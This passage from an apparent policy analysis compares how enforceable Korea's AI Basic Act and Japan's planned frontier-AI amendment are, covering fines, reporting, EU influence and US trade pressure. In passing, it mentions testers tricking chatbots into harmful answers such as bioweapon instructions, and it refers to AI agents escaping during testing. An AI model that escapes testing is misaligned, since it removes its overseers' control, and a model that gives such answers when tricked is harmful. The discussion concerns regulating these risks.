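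The changes between 11 and 18 November are a better clue. The group separated reports of serious harm from answers to the state's questions, expressly limited penalties to indirect ones, and promised to respect trade secrets and avoid duplicate filings. Anthropic and Google had discussed incident reports, and SB Intuitions had raised trade secrets, so the hearing may well have shaped these points. But the choice of indirect penalties could equally come from Japanese drafting habits, since four of the group's seven members had helped to prepare the 2025 Act.

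Anthropic wanted regular reports whether or not anything had gone wrong, while Google wanted as little as possible required before harm occurs. The outline is closer to Google's position, because a provider with no accidents and no questions from officials would have nothing to file. The state would therefore have to notice a problem before it could learn more about it.

### Would the amendment be enforceable?

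One clear advantage of the draft over Korea's Article 32 is that officials could check part of the safety duty without the company's cooperation. For example, the AI Safety Institute can use an ordinary account to test whether a chatbot explains how to make a biological weapon. Korea's main duty is to assess and mitigate risks, and most of the evidence of compliance is in the developer's files.

The definition of a breach would still need work. Testers can trick almost any chatbot into a bad answer if they try for long enough, so the criteria must specify how hard they may try and how many failures are too many. If the criteria require only "necessary measures", a company can dispute every recommendation. Security professionals also ask questions that look like an attacker's. Faisal reports that providers of systems with offensive cyber capabilities would have to verify their users as well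 as refuse to help with attacks, which would let them answer some of these questions.

The power to demand reports on pain of punishment would be an improvement on the 2025 Act for obtaining evidence that only the company holds. According to Faisal, the bill would also punish false reports and allow inspections of company premises. But an inspection in Tokyo would often find only a sales office, because the large American developers keep their training and test records elsewhere. Officials would therefore depend on written answers, which they could check against the institute's own tests and what the company has published in California.

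Japan's reported maximum fine is too small to matter by itself. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, it equals about 33 minutes' turnover, compared with 11 days' for the European maximum and a little over a minute's for the Korean one. It is 30 times the Korean maximum but less than 0.5% of the estimated $140 million cost of a training run at 10^26 FLOP.

A criminal record or a prison sentence would worry managers in Japan more than the fine. Managers in San Francisco have less to fear, because Japan's extradition treaty with the United States covers only offences punishable by more than a year in prison, so it would not cover an offence with a one-year maximum.

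Officials could usually find someone to receive an order, because the Companies Act requires foreign companies that do continuing business in Japan to appoint a representative there. Anthropic and OpenAI both have Japanese subsidiaries that took part in the hearing. A developer with many Japanese users but no office in Japan would be much harder to deal with. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), which relays an earlier Kyodo report, describes the aim as being able to act against malicious companies that refuse to talk. Such companies are the least likely to pay a fine from a country where they have no assets. Japan would need some power to restrict their services, but the reports mention only orders about safety measures, not suspension or withdrawal.

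Publicity may influence a well-known company more than the penalty. Faisal reports that the government could name companies that ignore recommendations or orders. Japanese banks and public bodies would hesitate to buy from an AI provider that the state had publicly declared unsafe, so a provider that wants their business would probably comply at the recommendation stage. The privacy regulator gets most of its results this way. In both cases, the approach is weaker against companies that have no reputation to protect.

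Japan's draft does better than Korea's Act at attaching consequences to violations, though some providers could still break the rules without consequence. The reporting duties look enforceable against a company with staff and customers in Japan. The safety duty would be enforceable against the same company only once officials issue an order, because earlier failures carry no penalty. Both duties would probably be symbolic for a provider with no presence in the country.

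Domestic demand for enforcement is stronger than it was for privacy surcharges, which Japanese industry opposed. SB Intuitions argued that domestic companies would bear an unfair share of the burden if foreign ones escaped the law, so Japanese developers have a commercial reason to want it enforced against their American and Chinese competitors. But most companies that buy AI in Japan have a reason to oppose enforcement when it threatens a service they use.

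## Does outside pressure push Korea and Japan to enforce?

When Korea and Japan strengthened their privacy laws, they stood to gain an EU adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow in freely from Europe. Nobody offers either country a comparable benefit for a strict AI law. The most insistent foreign pressure on Korea's AI Basic Act comes from American industry, which wants weaker enforcement.

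### Why copying the EU AI Act earns nothing

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe, so before European data goes to Korea, the Commission has to judge whether the Korean statute and regulator will protect it. The AI Act controls AI coming into Europe, which stays under European supervision, so the Commission has no need to judge Korean AI law. A Korean company that sells hiring software in Germany will have to meet the EU's high-risk duties from December 2027 even if it already meets Korea's, and it would owe the same duties if Korea had no AI law.

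In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought it "currently implausible" that Europe would spread its AI rules through trade conditions, because the law would probably lack equivalency clauses, under which the EU accepts another country's rules as good enough. As they expected, the final Act has only a loosely similar provision, Article 39, which lets testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU certify products for the European market. That could make certification easier for a Korean manufacturer, but few of the Act's listed uses need an outside assessor. Such an agreement would also concern the competence of laboratories, so Korea could have one without ever fining an AI company.

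The EU's AI rules offer no equivalent of an adequacy decision, and this probably matters more for who enforces the law than for how large the fines are. Adequacy did much to give both countries independent privacy regulators, but Korea's large fines had domestic causes. In AI, the Korean ministry that supervises companies also promotes them, and Japan's AI headquarters is the cabinet. A privacy regulator with either arrangement would have failed the Commission's adequacy test.

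### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung were forecasting from the Commission's draft of April 2021, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. They described four channels through which European rules could enter foreign statutes:

- **Blueprint adoption.** A government copies the rules because it thinks they are good or sees them working.
- **Multilateralism.** The EU promotes its rules in treaties and standards bodies.
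- **De facto effect.** Companies that already follow the EU rules worldwide press other governments to bind their local competitors too.
- **Conditionality.** The EU makes trade or market access depend on similar rules.

They thought other countries would probably adopt parts of the EU's rules, and that the requirements for high-risk systems might become an international gold standard.

| Channel | Expected in 2022 | Korea by December 2026 | Japan by December 2026 |
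|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint adoption | Plausible | Copied the method of listing sensitive uses, and some labelling rules | Copied nothing into the 2025 Act; compared EU rules when planning the amendment |
| Multilateralism | Plausible | Has not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention | Signed the convention but has not ratified it |
| De facto effect | Possible, but rare in the past | American trade associations lobbied against the Act | Anthropic asked for binding frontier rules; Google asked for narrow ones |
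| Conditionality | Implausible | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast was right about conditionality and half right about blueprints, but less accurate about which countries would copy European rules. They thought copying was most likely in countries that are smaller than the United States and China, need to be compatible with Europe, and have no large AI companies of their own to object. Korea copied despite having Naver and Kakao, while Japan, which depends mostly on foreign generative AI, copied nothing in 2025. Two countries can't refute a general claim, but the strength of citizens' groups and the ambitions of ministries explain these two cases better.

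Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a "Washington Effect" was unlikely, because the United States would probably not pass stricter rules than Europe. That reasoning works for companies, since a firm that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too. But legislators can copy whichever rule suits them, and Korea took its compute threshold from an American order more lenient than the EU Act.

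Even a correct forecast that countries will copy EU rules would be weak evidence that they will enforce them. Siegmann and Anderljung note that more than a dozen countries borrowed from the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, although the directive had led to little litigation in Europe. They therefore warn that its spread might have had limited practical effect.

### Does the European Code do the work for them?

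A company that has to meet a European rule can leave Europe, build a separate European version, or sell the European version everywhere. If it stays, it will choose a single version when

D > E,

where D is the cost of making and maintaining a second version and E is the cost of extending European compliance to everyone else, including any sales lost because the product is worse.

D is close to zero for a notice that tells users they are talking to a machine, because software can show the notice in one country and hide it in another. E is close to zero for a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, since the company tests the model once and the result applies in Japan as well as in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to extend European rules on risk management and record-keeping more readily than rules on notices. They thought companies were less likely to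 extend the rules on credit scoring, because lenders' markets tend to be regional, so Korean loan applicants can't rely on EU rules to protect them. Nobody can yet check the prediction for high-risk systems, because the EU postponed the duties that apply to them.

For frontier models, the Code of Practice makes some Korean and Japanese enforcement easier, because officials know which safety reports exist and can ask for them. They have to ask the company, because the Commission may share confidential material with foreign authorities only under an arrangement that protects its secrecy (Article 78). Negotiating such an arrangement would help MSIT get evidence more than raising its fine would, at least from companies that report to the Commission.

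Korea and Japan may need their own enforcement because companies don't always offer the same model with the same safeguards everywhere. In 2024 Meta withheld multimodal versions of its Llama models from Europe, citing uncertainty about European regulation, while releasing them elsewhere. If the Commission ordered a model off the European market, the developer could go on selling it in Korea and Japan. Even when the model is the same, a filter that stops a dangerous request in English may miss it in Korean, and the AI Office has little reason to check for that.

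### What American industry wants from Korea

On 18 August 2025, a week before President Lee Jae Myung met President Trump, six American trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to the US commerce secretary about Korean digital rules. CCIA's *Korea Digital Trade Multi association Letter to Sec. Lutnick* (2025) lists "an EU-inspired AI Act" among the barriers. The associations wanted Korea to commit to delaying the Act's "implementation or enforcement". The Act's resemblance to EU law was part of their complaint, so copying the EU may cause Korea political trouble with the United States without bringing it any benefit from the EU.

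That October, a letter from CCIA (2025) listed the Act's draft enforcement decree among measures that it said unduly targeted American firms. The National Foreign Trade Council, which co-signed the letter, gave more detail in a filing to the US Trade Representative (USTR) (NFTC, 2025). The council objected to compute thresholds, to labelling, to the domestic representative as a possible "disguised local presence mandate", and to the ease with which officials could start investigations. The filing gives the wrong date for the Act's entry into force and attaches the compute threshold to high-impact AI instead of the safety duties in Article 32. Still, the council chose its targets well, because without investigations and a local representative, MSIT would have little hope of enforcing anything against a company in California.

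The two governments then made a deal. Under USTR's *Fact Sheet* of November 2025, they commit to ensuring that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in digital services law and policy. It mentions network usage fees and online platform rules but not the AI Basic Act. According to *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*, an analysis from KEI, a Washington institute that studies Korea, the previous version of the deal had no terms on digital services.

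An American negotiator could still argue that the commitment covers AI. Korea's 10^26 threshold formally treats every nationality alike, but when the decree took effect it covered no Korean developers and probably a few American ones. NFTC makes the same argument about Japan's smartphone rules, under which the competition authority designated two companies, both American. Korea could reasonably reply that its threshold came from Washington and is also the law in California.

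### What the pressure has changed

| American objection | What happened | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's bills on large online platforms | The government slowed them after the November 2025 deal | Good: Korean press reports name the deal as the reason |
| Start date of the AI Basic Act | It took effect on schedule | None: the request failed |
| Enforcement of the Act | At least a year's grace period | Weak: Korean business wanted a delay too |
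| Domestic representative | Korea kept the duty but softened one trigger in the final decree | Timing only |
| Compute threshold | Still 10^26 | None: no change |
| Treatment of Coupang | The privacy regulator fined it anyway | None: the fine went ahead |

The documented case of outside pressure is over Korea's platform bills. Two days after the fact sheet, Park (2025), a reporter for the Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, expected the government and ruling party to put their Online Platform Act on hold. Free Press Journal's *US Trade Concerns Delay South Korea’s Push For New Laws* (2025) also attributed the delay to trade concerns. So Washington can delay a Korean digital bill, at least before the National Assembly has passed it.

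The evidence that outside pressure delayed enforcement of the AI Basic Act is circumstantial. In August 2025 the associations asked Korea to delay enforcement, and it did. But Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party legislator, had already proposed in April that the Act's regulatory duties be postponed by three years, and the ministry itself preferred light rules. The law professor who sits on Korea's presidential AI committee reports that the government weighed American companies' views with trade in mind. That makes some influence likely, but it does not show that Korea would have fined anyone in 2026 without the pressure.

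American officials have complained less about the AI Basic Act than American industry has. USTR's annual report on trade barriers, published in March 2026, had a new section on AI. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) describes that section as covering Korea's exclusion of American firms from bids to supply AI chips and cloud services, and does not mention the Act. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration tells exporters that the Act is "flexible" and distinct from the "more prescriptive EU model". Some companies are pleased with Korea's approach. In October 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised Korea for spending the Act's first year on guidance more than punishment, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. AWS also wants countries to align their rules on international standards. This is about the closest example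 so far of the lobbying that Siegmann and Anderljung described, but AWS is asking for similar rules while praising light enforcement.

Officials have reason to worry about the consequences of enforcement. After the Coupang investigation, the House Judiciary Committee released an interim report in July 2026 that found Korean regulatory practices discriminatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations* (2026). *US bill targets foreign officials over alleged discrimination against American firms* (Nam, 2026) describes a bill that could bar the officials responsible for such treatment from entering the United States, with Coupang as its leading case. Korea's trade minister spent four days in Washington that month telling legislators and companies, including Google and Apple, that Korean digital policy does not discriminate (박, 2026, *美 301조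 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'*).

The maximum fine under Korea's AI Basic Act is about $21,000. Americans bought $42.5 billion of Korean cars and parts in 2025, so one extra percentage point of tariff on them would come to about $425 million a year, roughly 20,000 times the maximum fine. No American official has threatened car tariffs over the Act, and it would be odd to start a trade dispute over so small a fine. Still, the possible loss is so much larger than the fine that it gives a ministry a reason not to penalize an American developer.

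Korea still faces the threat of US tariffs. In November 2026 USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and warned that the rate could reach 25% if Korea failed to meet its commitments (Lee 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). It is unclear whether an AI fine would count as a broken commitment. By mid-September, USTR had not acted on a petition to investigate Korea's treatment of Coupang under Section 301, the US law on unfair foreign trade practices.

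Japan has faced less pressure than Korea. In its filing, the NFTC complains about Japan's medicine prices, cloud security rules and smartphone act, which it describes as modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act. It does not complain about the AI Promotion Act, presumably because that act imposes no legal duties. The planned amendment could draw objections because it would mostly bind American companies. As of April 2026, Japan and Korea each had only a framework with Washington and no signed reciprocal trade agreement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026). American negotiators could therefore still raise the amendment, though there is no record yet that they have.

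### Europe's own delay

The Digital Omnibus made it easy for critics of the Korean Act to ask why Korean hospitals and recruiters should comply in 2026 if the EU needs until December 2027 to apply its high-risk rules. The argument has some force, because Europe's stated reason for the delay was that standards and authorities were late, and MSIT has also been late with its notice on high-impact AI. But the Omnibus can't explain Korea's grace period, which MSIT announced in mid-November 2025, about a week before the Commission formally proposed the delay, although people in Brussels had been discussing one for months.

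The argument does not help a frontier developer either, because the EU did not postpone its rules on general-purpose models. The EU's postponement of other rules is therefore no reason for Korea to enforce Article 32 leniently.

The EU's delay is of little practical use to Japan, which has no high-risk duties to postpone. Officials who declined to copy those duties in 2025 can reasonably feel vindicated. But the working group on the amendment was looking at the part of European law that the EU did not delay.

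### A treaty without force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* quotes European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen greeting it with "Europe's AI Act is going global".

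The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. Japan, which took part in the drafting, signed on 11 February 2025. Korea was not among the non-European countries that Council of Europe (2025) lists as drafters, and it has not signed, though it could still seek to join. Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and the EU, but only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member.

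If Japan ratified the convention, it would need oversight bodies that act independently and have the necessary powers, similar to what the Commission looked for in privacy regulators. A cabinet headquarters would be hard to describe that way. But the convention sets no fines, and each party chooses how to deal with private companies. The EU declared that it would use the AI Act. Japan could choose "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did when it signed, and might offer its existing guidelines. The convention also exempts research on systems not yet in use, so it would have done little about AI agents that escape during testing.

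### Alarm at home

Japan changed course in 2026 more because it feared cyberattacks and because government inquiries had gone unanswered than because of pressure from foreign governments. European and Californian law served as a precedent, but the EU already had the same duties in law in May 2025, when the Diet passed a law without them.

Korean privacy law gives similar evidence from a harder test. Washington objected to the Coupang case, but a leak affecting tens of millions of people had made inaction politically damaging, and the regulator went ahead. Foreign pressure may well be decisive when few people at home care about a rule, as is roughly true of Article 32 now. It probably would not be decisive after a serious attack on a Korean bank or hospital with the help of a commercial model, although MSIT would still have only a small fine to impose.

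Korea also worries about losing access to American models. In August 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the new head of AI policy on the presidential committee, warned that export controls on the best models could return at any time, citing an American control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that June. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that Ha wants Korea to keep building its own models. A regulator's strongest threat against a foreign developer is to shut it out of the market, but that threat is weak when the government fears the exclusion more than the developer does.

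This would change if a Korean developer passed 10^26 FLOP. It would be the first developer under Article 32 with its headquarters, staff and training logs within MSIT's reach, and the government would very likely have funded it to help it succeed.
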